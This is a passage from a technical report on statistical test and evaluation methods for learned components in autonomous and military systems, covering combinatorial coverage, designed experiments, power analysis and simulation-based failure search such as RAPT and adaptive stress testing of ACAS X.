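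Eight of the 67 combinations in the Northern data were missing from the Southern data, a set difference of 12%. Only one of the 60 Southern combinations (2%) was missing from the Northern data. All eight combinations missing from the Southern data involved images with planes. For instance, the Southern data had no plane images in the lowest brightness bin. Without further training, the network trained on the Southern data reached 93% accuracy on the Northern data, below the desired 98%.

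The gaps plausibly explain the drop, and they could have warned an operator before the network was moved. But this is only one pair of regions, and a measure unrelated to accuracy would have an even chance of ranking the two transfers correctly. No one can calculate from a set difference of 12% that accuracy will fall by five percentage points, or by any other amount.

### Rotated digits and the dispute over coverage

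Cody and colleagues ran a larger test in 2022 on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images and tested it on 10,000 images at each of six rotations. Each image had four factors:

- the digit itself
- whether the digit normally contains a closed loop
- the average pixel value, in four bins
- a region, in a grid of 25

They assigned the region using a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers. They reduced the list to two coordinates and divided the resulting square into a grid. Each image has four factors, and so six pairs of factor values. They counted an image as uncovered if at least one of these pairs never appeared in the upright images.

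| Rotation | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images | Upright pairs missing from rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from upright images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 31% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 24% | 9% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% | 28% | 9% |

The difference in accuracy between covered and uncovered images is the best evidence here because it holds the rotation fixed. At 45 degrees, the network correctly labelled about 49% of the 8,317 covered images and 18% of the 1,683 uncovered ones. Testers who want a hard test set could reasonably start with the uncovered images. Part of the difference may come from the digits, since a rotated 0 is easier to recognise than a rotated 4. The uncovered group probably has a different mix of digits. Coverage also does not guarantee a correct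 label, since the network mislabelled more than half of the covered images at 45 degrees.

The last two columns are less encouraging. The share of rotated pairs that are new to the network hardly changes as accuracy falls, although one would expect it to rise. The share of upright pairs missing from the rotated images does rise steadily. In California, the first measure fitted the results, and the second would have picked the wrong transfer as the risky one. A tester with a third dataset has no settled rule for which measure to trust.

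Cody and colleagues presented their results as a refutation of Li and colleagues, who had reported that coverage did not track errors on natural images. They defended this comparison by arguing that coverage of the data is equivalent to coverage of a network's input layer. The argument is weak, because Li and colleagues had measured activity inside networks, whereas two of Cody and colleagues' four factors come directly from the true label and a third comes from a separate network. It is also debatable whether a handwritten digit rotated 90 degrees is a natural input.

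A simpler explanation for the correlation is that accuracy and similarity to upright images both fall as rotation increases. Any measure of that similarity would therefore correlate with accuracy, even 90 minus the rotation angle. When Cody and colleagues left out the region factor, the only one that responds to rotation, the correlation disappeared. The digit results do support the narrower claim that combinations of well-chosen factors can identify images that a network is more likely to misclassify than others at the same rotation.

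Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, looked for a more general pattern in six public datasets covering subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They trained three kinds of classifier on each dataset. For each classifier, they split the test data into examples it classified correctly and examples it classified incorrectly, then calculated the share of training combinations missing from each group. The two shares differed in 17 of the 18 dataset-classifier pairs.

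But a small group contains fewer combinations than a large one, so it will be missing more of the training combinations whatever the cause of the errors. When a classifier is 90% accurate, the group of incorrectly classified inputs is only a ninth the size of the correctly classified group. The one pairing with almost no difference had an accuracy of 48%, which makes the groups nearly equal in size. Cody and Freeman also found that the differences grew with accuracy, as would be expected if group size affected them. Without a comparison between groups of equal size, the study provides little evidence that coverage can be used to predict errors.

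### Choosing images for retraining

Developers can also use a list of missing combinations to choose which images to add to the training data. In the California project, Cody and colleagues looked for five-way combinations that appeared in the North but not the South. They added the Northern images with these combinations to the Southern training set, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining Northern images. They then repeated the process with the same number of randomly chosen images.

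| Images added | Accuracy, chosen by set difference | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 146 (combinations that include the label) | 96% | 95% |
| 157 (all combinations) | 97% | 95% |

These are good results for so few images, but the comparison favours the set difference. The chosen images were probably harder than average, and moving them into the training set also removed them from the test set. At 95% accuracy, a network gets about 540 of the 10,849 Northern images wrong. If all 146 chosen images were among those errors, removing them would raise accuracy to 96.3% without any improvement in the network. That is unlikely, but after rounding, the effect could account for much of the gain. A fixed Northern test set, kept apart from both selections, would have shown how much of the gain came from training.

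The digit experiments gave the opposite result. When Cody and colleagues retrained the upright-digit network only on uncovered images rotated by 60, 75 or 90 degrees, its accuracy did not improve. Adding 50 or 100 uncovered images to a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. They did better by sampling from all the images in the regions that contained uncovered ones. Their explanation is that isolated edge cases distort what the network has learned, whereas a broader sample connects the edge cases to ordinary ones. For the notional munition, that would mean photographing buses throughout the night, at several ranges and against several backgrounds, instead of adding a few of the strangest images.

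In another of their digit tests, a network trained on digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees did better than one trained only on digits at 15 degrees. On images at 30, 45 and 60 degrees, it had 232 uncovered images instead of 1,337, and its accuracy on covered images was 85% instead of 75%. But better coverage was not its only advantage, because it was trained on 12,000 images instead of 9,000, and one of its training angles, 30 degrees, was also a test angle.

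*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) used missing combinations to decide which unlabelled examples people should label first. It ranked examples by the number of new combinations in each, giving smaller combinations more weight. On six public datasets, an established method that selects the examples on which several classifiers disagree came first most often, in seven trials. A hybrid that multiplied the coverage score by the classifier's uncertainty came first in six trials. Coverage looks like a useful addition to existing methods rather than a replacement for them. It looks especially useful when the labels may later train a different model.

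### Bins, factors and repeated trials

Combinatorial methods need a short list of levels, but range, brightness and temperature are continuous. Testers must divide them into bins and treat every value in a bin as equivalent. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo thought this assumption was often reasonable for ordinary software. It is much less safe for a network, whose output can change with a tiny alteration to the image, so one success at "long range" is weak evidence for the rest of the bin. Narrower bins help but require more tests. Dividing range into ten bins instead of three would raise the minimum for two-way coverage from 16 tests to 40, and for three-way coverage from 64 to 160. Widening the bins makes coverage look better even when the test images are the same.

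Someone also has to choose the factors. If snow isn't on the list, the coverage figure won't show that the dataset has none. Irrelevant factors produce gaps that don't matter, which testers may spend money filling. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes finding the important factors by training networks with and without particular combinations, a form of designed experiment, and applies the method to a public set of satellite images of aircraft.

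It is unclear whether the interaction rule holds for neural networks. The evidence for it comes from hand-written programs, where a fault often lies in a branch that depends on two or three conditions, whereas a network mixes all its inputs at once. The closest recent evidence comes from *TestifAI* (2026), which studies inputs altered in several ways together. It criticizes earlier combinatorial work on deep learning for pursuing coverage without predicting how the alterations interact. Its method used tests with one or two alterations to predict the results with three or four, and its overall estimates of robustness were off by less than 7%. This suggests that small combinations explain most of a network's average behaviour, but an average can hide the exceptions that determine whether a network meets a requirement of one error in 1,000.

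Coverage also ignores frequency. A training set of 50,000 images with one bus at night covers "bus at night", but a single image will hardly affect what the network learns. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) developed measures of how often each combination appears. In what they describe as a pilot study, they used one public dataset to test how imbalance affects several classical machine-learning algorithms. Uneven data sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Standard feature-importance rankings did not predict which would happen, and adding more data did not always help. Collecting equal numbers of every combination may therefore not be the best remedy.

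The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation helped fund Lanus and Freeman's work. NIST lists the same office among the participants at a September 2024 workshop that opened NIST's joint project with Virginia Tech. Virginia Tech's *Data Assurance for AI Test and Evaluation* lists a 2025 paper on CODEX, a tool for calculating these measures. The published experiments used digits, tables of public data and satellite photographs, but not infrared images from a seeker, where smoke, engine heat and the time of day may interact differently.

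Even a complete covering array gives weak evidence about failures that happen only some of the time. In ordinary software, a faulty combination usually fails every time, so one test exposes it. An image classifier may mislabel only some images of a bus at night through smoke, because the images differ even though the network always gives the same answer for the same image. If it mislabels 10% of them, one test has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and testers would need 29 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

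Eight of the tests in the 16-test array present a non-target, either a lorry or a bus. A classifier with a false-target rate of one in 100 in every condition, ten times the permitted limit, would pass all eight about 92% of the time. It would still pass all 32 non-target tests in a balanced 64-test array about 72% of the time.

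## Designed experiments for estimating performance across conditions

To estimate how often the component works under each combination of conditions, testers need a designed experiment, which is a set of trials planned to measure how much each factor changes performance, with error bars. A covering array only ensures that testers try certain combinations. For the notional classifier, the experiment might show that smoke lowers the share of correctly labelled vehicles by 15 percentage points, give or take five.

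R. A. Fisher developed most of the ideas behind designed experiments at an agricultural research station in the 1920s and 1930s, and the chemical industry adopted them in the 1950s, according to the National Academies' *A Short History of Experimental Design, with Commentary for Operational Testing*.

*Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman and Kerr, 2023) describes the usual precautions of randomising trials, repeating them, and grouping similar ones into blocks. If testers ran all the smoke trials on one rainy day, they couldn't separate the effect of smoke from that of rain. Running some trials with smoke and some without on each day, in random order, avoids this. Repeating a trial with a neural network requires a new approach to the vehicle, because the network always gives the same image the same label.

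### Factorial designs and the logistic model

Suppose these are the classifier's true rates of correct labelling, which the testers don't know:

| | No smoke | Smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 95% | 90% |
| Night | 90% | 65% |

A full factorial design tests every combination of levels, so testers don't have to assume anything about how the factors combine. Testers who changed one factor at a time would test on a clear day, a clear night and a smoky day. They would find that darkness and smoke each reduce performance by five points, but miss the 30-point loss when the two occur together.

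A main effect is the change that one factor causes, averaged over the others. An interaction is the extra change when factors occur together. When each trial ends in a right or wrong label, testers usually estimate both with logistic regression, which models the odds of success so that no prediction can fall outside 0 to 100%:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁N + β₂S + β₃NS

Here p is the probability of a correct label, N is 1 at night and 0 by day, and S is 1 with smoke and 0 without. A computer finds the values of β that best fit the results. If β₀ is 3 and the other three are −0.8, the formula reproduces the table. On a clear day the right-hand side is 3, so p is 95%. Either darkness or smoke alone reduces the right-hand side to 2.2, so p is 90%. Together they reduce it to 3 − 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.6, so p is 65%. Without the interaction β₃, the prediction for a smoky night would be 80%.

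(With this 0-and-1 coding, β₁ is the effect of night when there is no smoke. Coding the levels as −1 and 1 makes it an average over both levels of smoke, on the log-odds scale.)

Chance's *Informing the Warfighter* describes a real test of a system that keeps a lock on moving targets. Testers varied the time of day and the target's size and speed, and scored each trial as a success or a failure. Logistic regression showed an interaction between time of day and size, and poor performance against large, fast targets at night. Simple averages did not show this weakness, and few people would have expected large targets to be the difficult ones.

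### Designs that test fewer conditions

A full factorial for the notional classifier has 1,152 conditions before any repeats. Fractional factorial designs test a chosen part of the full set. Suppose testers add two ranges to the example above, range has no effect at all, and they test four of the eight conditions:

| Time | Smoke | Range | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | absent | long | 95% |
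| Night | absent | short | 90% |
| Day | present | short | 90% |
| Night | present | long | 65% |

The long-range conditions average 80% and the short-range ones 90%. This difference of ten percentage points comes from the interaction between darkness and smoke, but it looks like an effect of range because the two are confounded, meaning that this design can't separate them.

Poor planning can also confound two test conditions. J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, gave an example in his office's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013). Testers of a precision weapon called APKWS had made every low-altitude run at short range and every high-altitude run at long range, so nobody could tell whether altitude or range had caused the difference in performance.

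Fractional designs assume sparsity of effects, meaning that a few main effects and low-order interactions dominate. With six two-level factors, a well-chosen half of the 64 conditions can separate every main effect and two-way interaction if interactions of four or more factors are negligible. In DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013), Gilmore considered models with two-way interactions usually adequate for operational testing.

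Optimal designs suit less regular problems, such as those where factors have different numbers of levels or some conditions are hard to arrange. Testers specify a model and a budget, and an algorithm picks the trials. For the notional classifier, a model with all main effects and two-way interactions has 95 coefficients (a constant, 14 for main effects and 80 for interactions), so estimating them requires at least 95 different conditions. The common D-optimal criterion picks trials to maximise the determinant |XᵀWX|, which minimises the joint uncertainty in the coefficients. Each row of X describes one trial, and W weights it by p(1 − p). Testers therefore have to guess p before running the trials meant to estimate it. The design is also optimal only for the specified model. If the model omits an interaction, the algorithm may choose no trials that would reveal it.

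Space-filling designs spread trials evenly over continuous factors such as range and sun angle. A Latin hypercube, a common design of this kind, divides each factor into as many equal intervals as there are trials and places one trial in each, so 20 trials at ranges from 1 to 5 kilometres would include one in every 200-metre interval. The tester then fits a flexible surface to the results. This assumes little about the surface's shape except that nearby conditions give similar results.

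DOT&E lists space-filling and combinatorial designs as ways to find problem cases, mainly when repeating a test always gives the same result. Gilmore thought covering arrays, a type of combinatorial design, were usually inappropriate for measuring performance across an operating envelope because they have little power to detect differences. A learned classifier doesn't fit neatly into either use, because its results can vary between images taken in the same conditions.

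### How many trials it takes to see a difference

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. The significance level is the probability of reporting a difference when there is none. For two success rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of trials needed in each condition is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

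Detecting a difference between 90% correct in one condition and 80% in another takes (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196 trials per condition, or about 400 in total. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and the 0.84 to 80% power.

A factorial design can use the same 400 trials to compare day with night, smoke with no smoke, and long range with short. With six two-level factors, changing one factor at a time from a baseline would need seven groups of 200 trials, or 1,400 in total, to estimate each factor's effect with the same precision.

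Interactions take more trials to detect. With 200 trials in each of the four conditions in the first table, testers would have only about a 37% chance of detecting the interaction between darkness and smoke, even though it lowers performance from 80% to 65%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 600 trials per condition, or 2,400 in total. Rare errors require even more testing. Distinguishing an error rate of one in 1,000 from two in 1,000 takes about 23,500 presentations in each condition.

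For this reason, DOT&E pressed testers to replace pass/fail results with continuous measures such as miss distance. For a classifier, the measure could be the score the network calculates before it picks a label. If scores followed a normal distribution with the same spread in both conditions, distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one would take about 80 trials per condition instead of 200. But networks can give very high scores to wrong labels, so a good average score doesn't rule out confident mistakes.

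Gilmore also objected to calculating power for a single average across all conditions. If a weapon always works in one set of conditions and never in another, an average of 50% is meaningless. He made an exception for requirements like those for body armour, where testers must reject anything that they can't show meets the threshold. The notional classifier's limit on false targets is arguably a requirement of this kind, but testers should still report estimates for separate conditions alongside the average.

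Power calculations can also show that a proposed cut to testing goes too far. According to Chance, the Navy considered halving the number of live shots for the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which has to find one ship among many. The test team recommended against the cut after showing that half the shots would be too few to detect differences between the live results and the simulation meant to fill gaps in the live testing.

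### Systematic inclusion and exclusion

Experimenters can vary a network's training data as well as its test conditions. In 2024 Lanus and colleagues introduced systematic inclusion and exclusion, which identifies the conditions whose absence from training matters. As Lanus and Freeman describe it, the method works like this:

1. Choose the factors and levels, dividing continuous factors into bins.
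2. Build a universal test set that includes every combination of interest.
3. Pick one combination, such as "bus at night", and build a training set without it.
4. Train a network from scratch on that set, keeping the architecture, settings and number of training images the same as in the other runs.
5. Score the network separately on test images with the missing combination and on those without it.
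6. Repeat this for the other combinations, then test statistically whether leaving them out made a difference.

VTNSI's *CODEX*, the coverage tool from Virginia Tech's National Security Institute, includes the method and balances the universal test set.

The researchers tested it on *RarePlanes* (2020), a dataset of satellite images with labelled aircraft. They measured precision, the share of reported aircraft that were real, and recall, the share of real aircraft that the network found. Lanus, Lee and Freeman's slides from May 2024 give the p-values, each of which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the factor had no effect.

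| Factor | p-value for precision | p-value for recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biome | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
| Image resolution | 0.0296 | 0.0237 |
| Season | 0.1493 | 0.0383 |
| Viewing angle | 0.6406 | 0.2393 |

At the 5% threshold, biome, hour and resolution had significant effects on both measures, and season had one only on recall. Viewing angle had no significant effect on either, though this doesn't rule out an effect. Dividing the threshold by ten to correct for the ten comparisons would leave only biome and hour significant. The data also include images of the same airfields on different dates, so the images are not fully independent and the p-values may be too small. The effect of biome may also partly reflect differences between particular airfields.

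*AVOIDDS* (2023), a dataset and simulator for detecting other aircraft from a camera in flight, includes a simpler test that excludes certain regions from one detector's training images. This detector and another did about equally well on images from the Palo Alto area, but the one trained without the excluded regions did much worse on images from those regions.

These experiments measure how much leaving a condition out of training reduces performance. Smoke could still be difficult for a classifier that had trained on plenty of it, so testers also need ordinary trials with smoke. The method also requires training many networks. The notional classifier has 165 two-way combinations, so excluding each one once would take 165 new networks. Because training is partly random, testers may want to repeat it, and five runs for each combination would raise the total to 825.

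### Where designed experiments fail for learned components

The number of coefficients rises quickly with the number of factors. Paint, camouflage, haze, engine heat and camera temperature could all affect an infrared classifier. With 30 two-level factors, a model with all two-way interactions has 466 coefficients, and the three-way interactions add another 4,060.

Smooth models can also hide a large failure confined to one condition. For the classifier that mistakes half the buses for targets in just one of its 576 non-target conditions, an ordinary least-squares model with main effects and two-way interactions would estimate the error rate in that condition at about 6%, even if testers knew the exact error rate in all 576. The model would spread the rest of the error thinly over other conditions. An analyst who checked the model against the raw results would notice the discrepancy, but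 only if the design included that condition. A design that uses 95 of the 1,152 conditions has about an 8% chance of including it, unless testers already suspect a problem there.

Testers also can't rely on intuition to choose the difficult conditions. Both detectors in *AVOIDDS* did worse in clear weather than in most kinds of cloud, which their developers hadn't expected. A test team that assumed clear weather was easy and left it out would have missed this.

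An experiment can also omit important factors because nobody thought of them. Chance gives the example of an air-launched decoy that the military stored outdoors in rainstorms on Guam. Water got into the fuel bladder and the decoy failed to deploy, a fault that laboratory testing had not revealed. Such surprises are likely with learned components because, as Lanus and Freeman point out, testers may not know in advance which conditions affect these components, or even which conditions are present in an image.

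In live trials, randomisation stops an unrecorded factor from consistently varying with a recorded one. Anyone using an existing collection of images doesn't have that protection. If most of the night images came from one faulty camera, testers would wrongly attribute the effects of the camera's faults to darkness.

Recording a factor isn't always enough. DOT&E criticised a draft plan for testing the amphibious ship LHA-6 that would record the direction of incoming threats without controlling it. The ship's guns are not arranged symmetrically, so the direction could affect the result, and a test that didn't control it might never include some directions.

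### Sequential and adaptive designs

One answer to these problems is to plan the trials in stages. DOT&E's *Using Design of Experiments for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2009), an agreement with the military's operational test agencies, recommends using early test results to plan later tests. For the notional munition, engineers could screen 20 factors on cheap laboratory images, then use live trials to study in detail the six that matter most.

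Adaptive designs update the test plan as results come in. Freeman and Kerr report a preliminary trial with networks that identify and track people and vehicles. The team modelled how errors varied with conditions such as weather and camera quality, and proposed using such models to choose later tests. A tester could run trials where the error model predicts many errors or is very uncertain, refit the model with the results, and repeat. This would concentrate effort around a suspected weakness and, taken further, would become an automated search for failures. However, testers could still miss a failure confined to a narrow range of conditions if no early trial came near it.

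Adaptive testing complicates the statistics. Choosing difficult conditions raises the observed error rate, so testers must reweight the results before estimating the average error rate in normal use. If testers check for a significant difference at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first one they find, a nominal 5% risk of a false alarm becomes about 14%, which they can prevent by setting stricter thresholds in advance.

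Freeman and Kerr's team also studied how to decide when to stop testing using Bayesian methods, which update a probability estimate as data arrive. They applied these methods to past tests of Stryker armoured vehicles and calculated how many miles of driving the army could have avoided. That study concerned vehicle reliability, and it would be much harder to decide when to stop early for a neural network whose failures are rare and local.

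### How US operational testers adopted designed experiments

Military testers used to rely on methods such as single combat scenarios, changing one condition at a time, and "free play", in which nobody controlled the conditions. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) urged them to use modern experimental design more. *Report on the Test Science Roadmap* (Warner, 2013) traces the change from that study through a 2009 agreement to later training and guidance.

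The agreement did not settle how to apply the methods, so Gilmore issued DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments* (2010). It told the agencies what he would look for before approving a test plan:

- a goal based on the whole mission
- quantitative measures of success
- the factors that affect them
- a method for varying those factors across developmental and operational testing
- power and confidence calculations

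Adoption of designed experiments was uneven. In the June 2013 memo that criticised the APKWS test, Gilmore told the Navy's test force that most of its designs still concentrated on checking threshold requirements. Later plans were more ambitious. According to Chance, the design for the F-35 fighter's initial operational test covered nine mission areas in 110 trials.

The Pentagon's 2024 manual on operational testing of AI covers learned components, which the 2009 and 2010 documents and the June 2013 memo do not discuss. Two of the manual's concerns, random variation between training runs and the effects of compression, can be factors in a designed experiment. For the notional munition, engineers could train the classifier five times on the same data, compress a copy of each version, and test all ten networks on the same presentations. They could then estimate how much of a change in performance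 after retraining was due to chance, and whether compression reduced performance more in smoke or at night.

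## Simulation search for scenarios that cause failure

Scenario search looks for failures that occur only under a narrow range of conditions, which a designed experiment can miss. A program runs a simulator thousands of times and uses earlier results to choose each new scenario, so that the search moves towards conditions in which the component comes closer to failing. Researchers call this falsification when the aim is to find any scenario that breaks a stated requirement.

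### The search loop

Suppose testers want to find buses that the notional classifier mistakes for targets. The search has five steps:

1. Define the scenario space, which is the list of settings that the program may change and the range of each. It might include the bus's heading, its distance from the seeker, its engine temperature, the density of the smoke and the height of the sun.
2. Choose a score for how close a run came to failure. The classifier calculates one number for "target" and another for "not a target", then picks the label with the larger number. Subtracting the first from the second gives a margin, and a negative margin means a false target.
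3. Simulate a first batch of scenarios and record the margins.
4. Update a search model, which uses the results so far to estimate where low margins are likely.
5. Choose the next scenario with that model, simulate it, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until the program finds a failure or the computing budget runs out.

The margin helps the program decide where to search next, which a pass alone cannot do. If the classifier recognizes a bus with a margin of 4 at midday and 0.5 at dusk, it passes both times, but dusk is the better place to look next. The simulator also solves the oracle problem for a classifier, because the correct label is already known from the scene it rendered and nobody has to label the image.

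The program only sets the inputs and reads the outputs, so it treats the component as a black box. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) argues that this is often the only feasible option for large systems, including neural networks with millions of parameters. The survey distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

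### Ways to choose the next scenario

Random search chooses each scenario without using earlier results. If one scenario in 100,000 causes a failure, testers need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding a failure. At ten seconds a run, that would take one computer 35 days.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of scenarios. It discards those with high margins, then combines and slightly alters the rest to make the next generation. For example, combining a bus at dusk in thin smoke with a bus seen from behind might produce a bus seen from behind at dusk in thin smoke.

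Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators. It fits a surrogate model, a fast approximation that predicts the score from the settings. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Suppose it predicts a margin of 0.4 for one scenario, give or take 0.05, and 0.6 for another, give or take 0.3. A common rule subtracts twice the uncertainty from each prediction and picks the scenario with the lowest result. The results here are 0.3 and 0, so the program simulates the second scenario even though its predicted margin is higher.

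Reinforcement learning is suited to finding failures that develop over time. A second learned component, the adversary, chooses an event at each step, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft, and is rewarded during training when the system under test fails. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) also lists tree search and cross-entropy optimisation, which repeatedly shifts its random sampling towards the scenarios that have produced the worst results so far.

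### Turning a requirement into a number

The margin is an obvious score for a classifier, but a flight policy has to meet requirements that cover a whole flight. Temporal logic is a formal language for stating these requirements, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Its robustness measure scores a recorded run against a requirement with a single number, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if the run violated it.

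Suppose two drones must never be closer than 100 metres. If their separation over four seconds is 400, 250, 130 and 160 metres, subtracting 100 from each gives 300, 150, 30 and 60. Because the requirement must always hold, the robustness is the smallest of these values, 30. If the smallest separation were 90 metres, the robustness would be −10. The search tries to lower the robustness below zero.

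"Eventually" takes the largest value over time instead of the smallest. Within one moment, "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger. These rules let a computer score long requirements automatically, but the scores can guide a search badly. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The robustness at each moment is therefore the larger of the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100. For aircraft 2,000 feet apart horizontally, it is 1,500 whether they are 50 or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so the score doesn't change when the search brings them to the same altitude. Corso and colleagues describe rescaling the variables as one remedy, though it requires knowing their ranges.

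An annual competition compares falsification tools. The problems in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) include two neural-network controllers, one for a levitating magnet and one for a steam condenser, and a simulated F-16 with automatic ground-collision avoidance. The aircraft starts in a dive of 63 to 72 degrees, and the search picks the exact roll, pitch and yaw to try to make it hit the ground within 15 seconds.

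One competing tool, ARIsTEO, is for simulators that take hours per run. It searches a surrogate model, then checks each failure on the original simulator. If the failure doesn't occur there, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the surrogate and searches again. Another tool, ATheNA, combines the automatic robustness score with one that engineers write by hand. For two requirements about gear changes in a car, its developers gave the automatic score no weight. They wrote their own scores after reverse-engineering the models, which would be much harder with an opaque neural network.

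### The Range Adversarial Planning Tool

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to help military test ranges choose a small number of live tests for uncrewed vehicles. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version.

RAPT looks for performance boundaries instead of the worst failure. These are places in the scenario space where a small change in the settings causes a large change in the result. For example, moving an obstacle slightly might close a channel and make an underwater vehicle collide instead of turning back. Live tests are more informative near a boundary, where the result is in doubt, than far from one, where they will probably confirm what everyone expected.

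RAPT first simulates a batch of scenarios and fits a surrogate model to the results. It then picks new scenarios where the model predicts a steep change or its predictions are uncertain, so that it refines known boundaries and explores new areas. After the last run, it groups the scenarios by result and pairs close neighbours from different groups, which lie on opposite sides of a boundary. An engineer can compare the scenarios in each pair to see which setting changed the result.

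The 2017 version used a Gaussian process. On artificial test functions with known boundaries, it covered nearly all of a boundary with fewer than half the samples that a Latin hypercube needed. Gaussian processes become too slow with many settings and samples, so Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, replaced them with a simpler rule that favours places where neighbouring results differ and earlier samples are sparse. This rule converged in under 1,000 samples on a test function with two settings, but needed more than 10,000 to reach 90% coverage on a similar function with three.

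Mullins then tested simulated underwater vehicle software with 18 settings, such as the start time and the positions of obstacles. He submitted a million scenarios from RAPT and a million spread evenly across the space, which produced 883,000 and 850,000 valid runs respectively. RAPT found more examples of the rarer boundaries, but the two scenarios in each of its pairs were on average only about 10% closer together. This gain is modest for a search of this size, which suggests that boundaries are hard to locate precisely in 18 dimensions.

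In November 2017 the team went to the Navy's undersea test range at Keyport, Washington, to test RAPT's predictions. About 123,000 simulated scenarios had run successfully, but the schedule allowed only 24 runs on the water. The team chose five boundary pairs and simulated 2,000 slight variations of each scenario in those pairs. These simulations showed that three of the pairs were also close to boundaries that the main search had missed.

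On the water, the tidal data turned out to be wrong and the vehicle's speed differed from the simulation.

| What changed across the boundary | Result on the water |
|---|---|
| Whether the vehicle entered a no-go area near its first waypoint | Matched the simulation |
| Whether it abandoned its second waypoint | Matched at the waypoint, but the rest of the route differed |
| How many survey areas it finished before leaving to transmit data | Appeared after the team changed the time allowed for transmission |
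| Whether it resumed the mission after transmitting | Appeared after the team reduced the starting battery level |
| Whether it had enough energy to finish after transmitting early | Matched, but weather allowed only one run of each scenario |

Mullins reported that all the targeted behaviours appeared and described this as the first use of search-based testing to design field tests. The simulation predicted the kinds of behaviour well but was less accurate about the settings at which the behaviour would change. The software was hand-written, not learned. The team used no-go areas in place of physical obstacles and simulated the sonar that detected them, so the trial did not test perception.

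Random variation between runs also makes the search harder. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) simulated 40,000 scenarios ten times each, with errors in the vehicle's estimate of its position. Three runs of one scenario gave three different results: complete success, a safe return without finishing the mission, and a finished mission with a safety violation. In tests on artificial functions, RAPT's advantage shrank as the boundaries became more blurred, until its samples were no different from an even spread. Continuous measures such as distance from a waypoint gave much more stable boundaries than pass/fail results. A classifier whose errors vary between images taken in the same conditions could blur the boundaries in the same way.

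### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure, because almost any vehicle will crash if the search can choose absurd enough events. A car that swerves into oncoming traffic at the last moment will hit someone however good the other driver is, so developers learn little from that crash.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X is the successor to TCAS and takes its advice from tables that a computer optimised in advance, not from a neural network.

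The adversary in these tests controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. Its reward has three parts:

- At each step, it receives log p, where p is the probability density of the disturbance it chose.
- If the run ends in a near mid-air collision, it receives a bonus.
- If the run ends without one, it loses points in proportion to the closest distance between the aircraft.

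Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose that two three-step paths both end in a near collision. The steps of the first path have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the steps of the second have probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.5. The products are 0.001 and 0.0025, and the sums of the natural logarithms are −6.9 and −6.0, so the second path gets the higher reward despite its one unlikely step.

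The Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, so Lee and colleagues could not see its internal state. They therefore had the adversary choose seeds, the numbers that start a random-number generator. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same flight, so the search could return to any promising moment and try different seeds from there. The search method was Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of choices and runs most simulations on the branches with the best rewards, while still trying branches it has rarely explored.

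| Search | Starting encounters | Simulations per encounter | Near collisions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | In 18 encounters |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | In 25 encounters |
| ACAS X fails where TCAS does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 28 paths, from 10 encounters |
| TCAS fails where ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 39 paths, from 22 encounters |

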